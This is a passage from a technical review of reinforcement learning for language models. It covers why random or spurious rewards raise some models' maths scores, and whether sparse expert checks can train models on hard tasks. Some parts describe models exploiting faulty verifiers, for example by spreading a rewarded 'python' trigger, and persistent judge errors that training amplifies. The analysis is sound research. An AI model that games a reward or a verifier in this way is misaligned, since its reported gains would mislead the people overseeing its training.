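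The results were less clear when the runs were repeated. The two versions with a single update per set of answers stayed stable, but they made an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change. Runs with clipping switched off in the code kept the same number of updates but varied enormously, and some reached high scores. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues called their explanation a conjecture and said that other factors might contribute. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version presents clipping bias as the explanation.

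### Python that never runs

Strengthening a model's existing habits helps only if those habits are good. Shao and colleagues closely studied one habit, which they call code reasoning. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program. It had no way to run the program, so it made up the output, 10.816653826391969, and correctly concluded that the distance is 3√13.

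Before training, the model wrote Python in 65.0 percent of its MATH-500 answers. It got 60.9 percent of those right, compared with 28.0 percent of the answers written only in words. Random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. Rewards for format or for incorrect labels raised it to about 90 percent within 15 steps. With correct labels the share also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

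At step 150 of the random-reward run, the model answered 78 more of the 500 questions correctly than it had at first. A net 64 of these came from the 142 questions that it switched from answering in words to answering in code, where its accuracy rose from 23.9 to 69.0 percent. On the 268 questions it answered in code both times, accuracy fell by about 3 points.

Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" had much the same effect. Over 99 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code after 20 steps, and its score rose at least as much as when a prompt forced it to start in Python. When Shao and colleagues rewarded format only in answers without Python, the gain disappeared. But rewarding answers that matched incorrect labels raised the MATH-500 score just as much when answers with Python were excluded from the reward, so code was not the only useful habit. A reward for not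 repeating the same string more than ten times also helped. The published tests that exclude Python answers from the reward cover format, incorrect labels and correct labels, but not random rewards, so the evidence linking random rewards to code is only correlational.

Writing code hurts other models. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2-7B fine-tuned on worked examples, used code in 98.0 percent of its answers. It got 21.0 percent of those right, compared with 40.0 percent of its answers in words. Forcing Llama3.2-3B-Instruct to begin its answers in Python cut its score from 36.8 to 8.2 percent. Llama and the original OLMo2-7B wrote no code on their own. This fits the finding that random rewards rarely helped these model families, although a model may fail to improve for other reasons too.

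### Objections to the clipping account

Chen and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment with the same learning rate, group size and clipping limit, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy sometimes fell in runs with clipping and often rose in runs without it. Clipping was active on at most 0.2 percent of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction is too small for the model to learn anything from it.

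The experiment is stronger evidence than the calculation. With random rewards, the larger part of each update averages to zero, so its total effect grows only as the square root of the number of updates. A part 17 times smaller that always points in the same direction would match that total effect after about 17², or 290, updates, and a 300-step run makes 2,400.

Chen and colleagues find that clipping lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its choices. Without clipping, entropy rose during training. According to their formula for a policy with two choices, unclipped random updates lower entropy, to a first approximation, if the likelier choice has a probability below 0.824, and raise it if the probability is higher. When a choice is already nearly certain, a random step down changes its probability more than an equal step up.

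Lower entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for higher scores. Scores rose both in clipped runs with falling entropy and in unclipped runs with rising entropy. On harder training questions, a run could become very confident without becoming more accurate. Chen and colleagues therefore regard clipping as a stabiliser. It prevents failures like the distilled Llama model's unclipped run, in which gradients exploded after early gains.

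Oertell and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO with two methods that stay closer to the true gradient: RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other answers as its baseline, and REBEL, which approximates the natural policy gradient. With random rewards, RLOO and REBEL left the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B flat, while PPO and GRPO changed it considerably. In a bandit with two equally good actions, REINFORCE favoured neither, while GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start.

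The bandit result supports the idea that GRPO's modifications favour the model's existing tendencies. The language-model result supports it less well, because GRPO's score rose with one seed and fell with another, whereas a systematic bias should move the score in the same direction each time.

### Why stronger models might gain

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how many answers a coin toss misjudges. In a group of G answers, of which n are right, correct rewards would give the right answers a total advantage (before GRPO's division) of n(G − n)/G. Chen and colleagues call the amount that random rewards take away from this total the damage. Its average and variance are

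$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

With 16 answers, the average damage is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. Random rewards should therefore do less damage to strong models. This matches the experiments, where training was much smoother for models that started near 70 percent accuracy than for those that started near 50 percent.

But the average damage equals the advantage that correct rewards would have given, so it is small for a strong model only because the model had little left to learn. For any n, random rewards give the right answers an average advantage of zero, so the formula explains why strong models are stable but not why they improve. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with 2 right answers in 16 suffers the same average damage as one with 14. Chen and colleagues distinguish these cases by proving that when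 a model is right more than half the time, less of the damage comes from groups where the wrong answers that were rewarded outnumber the right answers that were not. This difference still does not push the model toward right answers.

### Layers that retrieve memorised answers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines the network's internals to find the cause, first measuring perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels, its perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the questions and answers together. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. The paper concludes that training made Qwen worse at modelling text in general while making particular answers easier to retrieve.

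To locate the change, the researchers copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying from the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research links to stored facts, recovered more than copying from the attention heads. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21, where the feed-forward blocks had also changed most. The researchers propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to the signal. Strengthening or weakening selected neurons in these layers raised or lowered accuracy on the leaked questions.

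These experiments give stronger evidence for where in the model the change occurs than for what the change is. A switch to writing Python might depend on the same layers. Llama is a weak control because it did not gain from this training, so the copying had no improvement to recover. On LiveMathBench, a newer test without signs of leakage, the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper attributes this to better formatting or to abilities the model already had, so even the paper's account allows for a second mechanism.

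### The same coin tosses, different models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked how much the effect of a random reward depends on the model being trained. They used checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B from pretraining, which uses mostly web text, and from mid-training, which adds curated text with more task-focused material. They tested the models on newly generated school arithmetic, so the models could not simply recall leaked questions.

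The main experiment used one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and random rewards were drawn once for each set. Both checkpoints were then trained on both sets for 500 updates, with identical answers and rewards. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved, and each row summarises 16 runs.

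| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

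Chance rewarded the same number of wrong answers for both learners, so that number cannot explain the difference between them. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points and accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The last row is more convincing, because its average gain would still be nearly 12 points without its best run.

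In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. They trained a later mid-training checkpoint, which solved 20.5 percent of the test problems, on two versions of these prompts, with 32 runs each. One version kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, and the other contained only random tokens. The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5 percent, while every measurement without it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

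Random-token questions have no correct answers, so training on them cannot have reinforced correct solutions or recalled answers. It could still reinforce a way of responding, such as working through steps and finishing in the required format. Mao and colleagues also describe an experiment by Clay and colleagues in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematical. With general chat prompts, the model improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

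### Reachability

These experiments measure what Mao and colleagues call reachability, the highest expected performance that training can attain from a given starting model within a fixed budget and a fixed set of allowed methods. Two checkpoints with the same current score can differ greatly in reachability. For example, two OLMo checkpoints each solved 3.5 percent of the arithmetic problems, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5 and 55 percent.

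Training with random rewards gives a lower bound on what a model can reach without information about which answers are right. A simple theorem shows that if the rewards are independent of the prompts, the answers and the training so far, replacing the answer checker with any other checker leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. The guarantee covers only the average over runs, because picking the best run requires the correct answers. The highest scores in these experiments therefore do not measure what training achieves without those answers.

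Across OLMo's development, the response to training fell into three stages:

- After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. The average gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
- After 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3.
- At 5 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent.

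The last stage was unstable. Over twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three. Another small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, did not respond strongly to random rewards at any checkpoint tested. Fine-tuning on worked solutions with the numbers masked also worked best at later checkpoints, which suggests that part of the pattern comes from the model's state and not from something specific to GRPO.

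Reachability, the idea that a model gained because it could reach a higher score, describes this pattern but doesn't explain what changed. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have learned to produce its existing solutions more reliably.

### What each account predicts

The explanations differ on which new models random rewards should improve, and on whether the improvement should carry over to questions that no model has seen.

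| Account | Models that should gain | Questions the model has not seen | Training without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens common habits (Shao and colleagues) | Those whose usual way of answering is also their best | Gains where the habit works | No gain on average |
| Fewer misjudged answers (Chen and colleagues) | Those already right on most training questions | Gains | Gains, if training stays stable |
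| Recall of memorised answers (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*) | Those that saw the test questions | Small gains at most | No clear prediction |
| Reachability (Mao and colleagues) | Those with skills they rarely use | Gains | No clear prediction |

Some OLMo checkpoints gained a great deal on generated arithmetic, which is evidence against memorised test answers as a general explanation. Memorisation may still explain Qwen's gains, which mostly vanished on newer competition questions. The arithmetic results also count against the idea that a model must already be right most of the time to improve, because the checkpoint with the largest average gain started at 13.5 percent. The random-token prompts are stronger evidence against both explanations, because they have no correct answers for a model to have memorised or to get right.

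These results best fit the explanation that random rewards change how a model answers, in models that are already close to a better way of answering. It is unclear whether clipping causes this change. Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both compared clipped and unclipped runs of the same model and reached conflicting conclusions, but a handful of seeds is too few when single runs can differ by 40 points or more. Running several dozen seeds with clipping and several dozen without it, for the same number of updates and on newly written questions, would distinguish a systematic effect of clipping from chance.

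## Expert reward on a small sample of outputs

Random rewards can at best bring out abilities that a model nearly has. Teaching it more requires informative judgements, which for some tasks only an expert can supply. Suppose a lawyer has time to check one in every hundred contracts that a model drafts in training. Under a sparse expert reward, the lawyer checks a randomly chosen share q of the drafts. Each checked draft gets the lawyer's reward multiplied by 1/q, here 100, and every other draft gets zero.

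The case for this scheme has three premises:

- The scaled reward is the expert's reward plus zero-mean noise.
- Policy-gradient training tolerates a lot of noise.
- The tolerance that researchers measured on easy tasks, where a program can check the answers, also holds on hard tasks that need an expert.

### Right on average

An output that deserves a reward of r gets r/q with probability q and zero otherwise, which averages to r. This holds for every output, so the noise has mean zero, as Williams's theorem requires. The lawyer has to pick the drafts at random. If the lawyer reads only drafts that look suspicious, training gives those drafts too much weight and ignores the rest, unless it divides each reward by the probability that the lawyer would read that draft.

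The theorem covers the plain policy gradient, and GRPO departs from it badly when the expert checks few answers. In groups of eight with 1 percent checking, 92 percent of groups contain no checked answer and about 0.3 percent contain two or more, so there are almost never two checked answers to compare. When a group contains one checked answer and it is right, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven unchecked ones get −0.38 each, whether or not they are right. Multiplying the rewards by 1/q doesn't change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. As *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows, a rewarded answer's advantage is √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of the group that gets a reward. The simplest repair is for the expert to check all eight answers to 1 percent of the prompts, which takes the same number of checks.

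### The flip rate that matches

The experiments with flipped rewards are the main evidence that training tolerates noise, and an exact comparison shows which flip rates correspond to which shares of checked outputs. Let the expert give +1/2 to a right output and −1/2 to a wrong one, which is the same as rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 1/2. Under sparse checking, the squared reward is 1/(4q²) with probability q and zero otherwise, so it averages 1/(4q). Under flips, every output gets +1/2 or −1/2, sometimes with the wrong sign. Dividing by J corrects the average and makes the squared reward 1/(4J²). Both schemes have the same mean, so their variances are equal when

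$$\frac{1}{4q}-\frac{1}{4}=\frac{1}{4J^2}-\frac{1}{4}, \qquad\text{that is, when } J=\sqrt{q}$$

For flips that are equally likely in both directions, J is one minus twice the flip rate, which gives these pairs:

| Flip rate | J | Share of outputs checked | Expert's reward multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 16% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4% | 25 |
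| 45% | 0.1 | 1% | 100 |
| 48.4% | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Checking 4 percent of outputs corresponds to a flip rate of 40 percent, which is near the highest rate researchers have tested successfully. The lawyer's 1 percent corresponds to a flip rate of 45 percent, where there is much less evidence. El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small models at a J of 0.1, and even with their correction, both scored far below what they reached with clean rewards.

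The two kinds of noise have equal variance but different distributions. With checks on 1 percent of outputs, the reward is zero 99 times in 100 and otherwise +50 or −50, while corrected flips at 45 percent give +5 or −5 every time. The totals behave alike over many thousands of outputs, but not in a single batch of 256, which contains between two and three checks on average and has about an 8 percent chance of containing none. Any safeguard that caps the size of an update will also reduce the effect of the rare large rewards more than that of the steady small ones.

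### Only the checks carry information

The update itself shows that noise is a misleading way to think about sparse checking. For N sampled outputs, the plain policy gradient is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{checked}}\frac{r_i}{q}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{qN}\sum_{\text{checked}}r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Since qN is the expected number of checks, the right-hand side amounts to the average over the checked outputs. The unchecked ones drop out, and the factor 1/q restores the size of the step. Checking 1 percent of 100,000 outputs therefore trains the model almost exactly as if it had written 1,000 outputs and the expert had checked them all, but it also uses computing time to generate the other 99,000.

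So the amount of information grows with the number of checks, not the number of outputs. An expert who checks 1,000 drafts provides the same information whether the model wrote 10,000 or a million. The number of judgements a task needs matters in practice, and q alone does not determine it.

By the same accounting, N rewards with some flipped carry about as much information as J²N clean ones. In their main run, Lv and colleagues trained the model on at most 19,200 questions with four answers each and flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions. That run contained as much information as clean rewards on about 770 questions, or roughly 3,100 judgements, which an expert could supply. But rewarding stock phrases alone had improved the same model nearly as much, so those judgements may have taught it very little.

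Training repeatedly on the same expert judgements saves money, but as the policy changes, those judgements concern outputs that the model rarely writes any more. Reuse also makes the expert's errors persistent. If an expert misjudges 100 of 1,000 drafts, those 100 mistakes return on every pass and no longer average out. Fitting a reward model to the judgements extends them to new outputs, but it brings back the persistent and exploitable errors of RLHF.

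Training repeatedly on a few questions can also limit how much a model improves on new problems, even when the rewards are perfect. Rahman and colleagues trained models on between 8 and 2,048 questions. The number of questions hardly mattered for the Qwen models in mathematics and science. The Llama models tended to memorise small sets and needed 512 or more questions to improve meaningfully on new problems.

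### One success in ten thousand

Suppose the model drafts an acceptable contract once in a hundred tries and the lawyer checks 1 percent of the drafts. The lawyer then sees, on average, one acceptable draft for every 10,000 that the model writes. The lawyer checks about 100 of those 10,000 drafts, and there is a 37 percent chance that all 100 are failures.

With the model's average reward of 0.01 as the baseline, a checked failure gets −0.01 × 100 = −1 and a checked success gets 0.99 × 100 = 99. Nearly all of the update comes from the single success. It reinforces everything in that draft, including its length and phrasing, because one example isn't enough to identify which features made the draft acceptable. With this baseline, the two-action example used earlier for zero-mean noise needs about 390 checks before the average gradient is two standard errors above zero. At 1 percent checking,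 that means 39,000 drafts, and the lawyer will have seen about four successes among the 390 checked.

The match with 45 percent flips is too pessimistic about sparse checking in one respect, because it was calculated for rewards of +1/2 and −1/2. A verifier with 45 percent flips would approve about 4,450 of the 9,900 failed drafts, while an expert who makes no mistakes would approve none. With the baseline at 0.01, the average squared advantage is about 1 under sparse checking and about 25 under corrected flips. But the lower noise doesn't produce more successes, which are scarce here.

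Hard tasks are slow to learn even with perfect rewards. Rad and colleagues solved their law of motion exactly for that case. In their solution, GRPO takes 3.7 times as long to reach 50 percent accuracy from 1 percent as from 10 percent, and 12 times as long from 0.1 percent. Under the same law, a plain update, which doesn't magnify rare rewards as GRPO does, takes 8 times as long from 1 percent as from 10 percent, and 76 times as long from 0.1 percent.

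Partial credit would help. If a lawyer scores each draft from 0 to 1, the model learns something from the 99 failures as well. Starting with easier contracts would also help, as long as the skill carries over to harder ones.

### Mistakes by experts and by cheap judges

Multiplying by 1/q also magnifies the expert's mistakes. If an expert misjudges a random 10 percent of drafts, J is 0.8 and each judgement is worth 0.8² = 0.64 of a perfect one. As with repeated judge scores, a second judgement is worth more on a new draft than on the same one, as long as drafts are easy to generate and the mistakes are random. Two judgements are together worth 1.28 perfect ones on separate drafts and 0.78 on the same draft.

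Mistakes that follow a rule do much more damage than random ones. Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that randomly flipping up to 30 percent of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact, while flipping the same share by a shared rule destroyed it. A lawyer who always prefers longer clauses introduces this kind of rule-based error, and neither selecting drafts at random nor adding more checks by the same lawyer removes it.

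A cheap judge could score every output instead, but such judges get worse as problems get harder. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without reference answers, and found that the models recognised right answers less reliably on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier missed 49.0 percent of the right answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest.

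One cause is that the verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. When GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, a check of its reasoning found a mistake in its own solution 39.1 percent of the time. Training on such a verifier would favour the answers the verifier would have given. These mistakes depend on the problem, so they would recur each time the problem came up in training.

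Stronger models' mistakes were also harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematical answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those written by Qwen3-32B. At a 17 percent rejection rate, J cannot exceed 0.17 even if the verifier accepts every right answer. Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than one model over the course of training, but a model's mistakes would presumably also become harder to catch as it improves.

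On mathematics problems that the models solved only 10 to 30 percent of the time, even the best verifiers levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 0.65, which corresponds to a J of 0.3. Balanced accuracy is the average of a verifier's acceptance rate on right answers and its rejection rate on wrong ones. If the errors were random, having a judge this accurate score every output would be as useful as having an expert check 9 percent of outputs, nine times the share the lawyer can check. On hard reasoning problems with three or four possible answers, balanced accuracy fell below 0.5, so J was negative.

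Majority votes have the same weakness. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite figures of 26 percent for MATH-500 and 73 percent for AIME 2024.

Zhou and colleagues tested only language models. A human expert who checks a contract by working out what it should have said could fail in the same way on a hard case, but the study's data can't show how often.

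### Training with partial access to true rewards

The closest experiments gave training a limited supply of correct rewards, although none of them multiplied rare rewards by 1/q.

Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty arithmetic verifiers with a perfect one. When a faulty verifier alone made accuracy stall, using the perfect verifier on every tenth step let accuracy rise, but with a delay. When the faulty verifier rewarded any answer containing "python", using the perfect one on every tenth step only slightly slowed the collapse in accuracy, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. A wrong answer containing "python" still earns a reward 90% of the time with the perfect verifier on every tenth step, and 50% of the time with it on every second step. In their other experiments, a trigger that earned a reward half the time did no lasting harm.

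In most of these runs, the trigger spread anyway. The model learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, the faulty verifier passed every answer, and the steps that used that verifier stopped producing updates. After that, training ran almost entirely on the perfect verifier's steps, which amounts to checking a small share of the batches in full. When used at one step in ten, the perfect verifier scored about 12,800 answers over the run, which was enough for models that could already solve 16 to 21 percent of the sums.

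Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained on majority votes for about 17,400 mathematics questions and bought the correct answers to 20 percent of them. The average scores on six mathematics tests were:

| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, plus correct answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
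| Votes, plus correct answers for the 20% with the most harmful votes | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| Correct answers for a predicted 20%, plus trusted votes | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for all questions | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Adding correct answers for a random 20 percent of questions to the votes did not help, and the runs still collapsed. Training only on the questions with correct answers, without the votes, did consistently better. The damage came from persistent errors in the other 80 percent of the labels, not from random checking. A scheme that gives unchecked outputs zero reward doesn't have these errors.

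The choice of questions mattered as well. CARE, the method in the fifth row of the table, uses a small classifier to predict how much knowing the correct answer would change a question's advantages. The change is zero if the vote was already right. In a group of eight answers, it is 2.8 if none is right, and 5.3 if a wrong answer wins the vote with four and the right answer gets three. CARE therefore uses its budget mostly on questions that the model sometimes gets right but votes wrongly on, which is a sensible way to find rare successes. It does not correct for the resulting bias in which questions the model learns from. An unbiased version would have to divide each question's contribution by its probability of selection.

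The experiment most relevant to hard tasks is a side result of that paper. On logic puzzles in which some characters always lie, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 0.8 percent of the test problems before training. Training on votes raised this to 3.6 percent, and adding correct answers for a random 20 percent of the puzzles raised it to 6.4 percent. CARE reached 21.0 percent, about the same as training on correct answers to every puzzle (20.9 percent). CARE was set to use no votes for this model and task, so its whole gain came from correct answers to a well-chosen 20 percent of the puzzles.

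An answer key, however, provides much more supervision per label than an expert's judgement of an open-ended draft. A lawyer's verdict on a contract applies only to that contract, while one correct answer can be used to check all eight attempts at a puzzle. About 2,700 label requests therefore provided 21,600 checked attempts.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) similarly used each check to decide the reward for a group of outputs. For each mathematics question, a system tried to prove the most common of the model's eight answers in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. If it found a proof, every attempt with that answer got a reward. The average score over nine tests and three small models was 37.1 after this training, compared with 37.0 after training with the correct answer to every question and 27.1 before training.

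Results on questions without a proof suggest how to treat unchecked outputs. The best result came from slightly penalizing the unproved majority answer and redistributing its weight among the other answers. Giving the whole group zero scored 35.8, compared with 31.7 for rewarding a randomly chosen answer and 31.0 for rewarding the majority answer. Groups that contribute nothing to training are therefore nearly harmless, unlike those that contribute noise or unverified votes. However, the questions with proofs are not a random sample, because a valid proof is possible only when the model's most common answer is right. The proof system also made mistakes, and only 84.5 percent of the answers it approved were correct.

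Gupta and Joshi conclude from experiments like these that a small amount of outside checking recovers most of the lost performance. That conclusion is fair for mathematics when 10 to 20 percent of outputs are checked, but it may not hold for tasks without an answer key when only 1 percent are checked.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

The best argument for transfer is that the mathematics does not depend on task difficulty. Sparse expert rewards are correct on average for contracts as well as for sums, and their noise has no pattern that a model could learn to exploit, so they are safer than a judge that repeats its mistakes. Wilson's results also show that, at practical batch sizes, a prompt's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in its outputs, because all prompts share the model's parameters. The model would then still improve on a kind of contract that the lawyer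 never checked, because of checks on other kinds.

There is some evidence of such carry-over to harder problems. Rahman and colleagues tested their models on science problems that two small untrained models had each solved in exactly one of 16 attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 14.5 points on these problems after training on eight science questions. Llama-3.2-3B gained only 1.8, so the result depends heavily on what the model learned before.

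The best argument against transfer is that the flip experiments may have measured something other than tolerance. Many of the models could already solve the problems, and training mostly made them do so more reliably, which takes only a weak reward signal and sometimes none. On a task the model can't yet do, the reward has to identify the rare good output, and no experiment that flipped rewards for whole groups or single answers was designed to test this. Rahman and colleagues trained only on questions that the model sometimes solved, and left the smaller models out of the graph puzzles because those models never solved any. These choices are sensible for an experiment, but they exclude the cases where an expert would be most useful.

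The argument against this approach is stronger for tasks such as contracts. The evidence for tolerance comes from thousands of clean judgements spread over many outputs, on problems with a reasonable rate of success. It supports using a scarce expert to make a model more reliable at something it sometimes does, but gives little reason to expect that a few hundred judgements will teach a skill the model shows once in a hundred attempts. The logic puzzles are the main evidence to the contrary, and those experiments relied on deliberate selection and an answer key.

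Any direct test needs a control run with random rewards, since models can improve a great deal from rewards that contain no information. A good control would shuffle the expert's verdicts among the checked outputs at each step and leave everything else unchanged, including the factor 1/q. Both runs would then have the same number and size of rewards, and only the connection between rewards and outputs would differ. Shuffling verdicts on the control run's own outputs would require a second set of expert checks, but a simulated expert, such as an answer key that training can rarely consult, avoids the extra expert work. The test questions should be new and hard, and the expert or the key should score all of the final answers. Both runs also need many seeds, because at a success rate of 1 percent, 1,000 checks contain only about ten successes, and the result could depend on which outputs those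 are.
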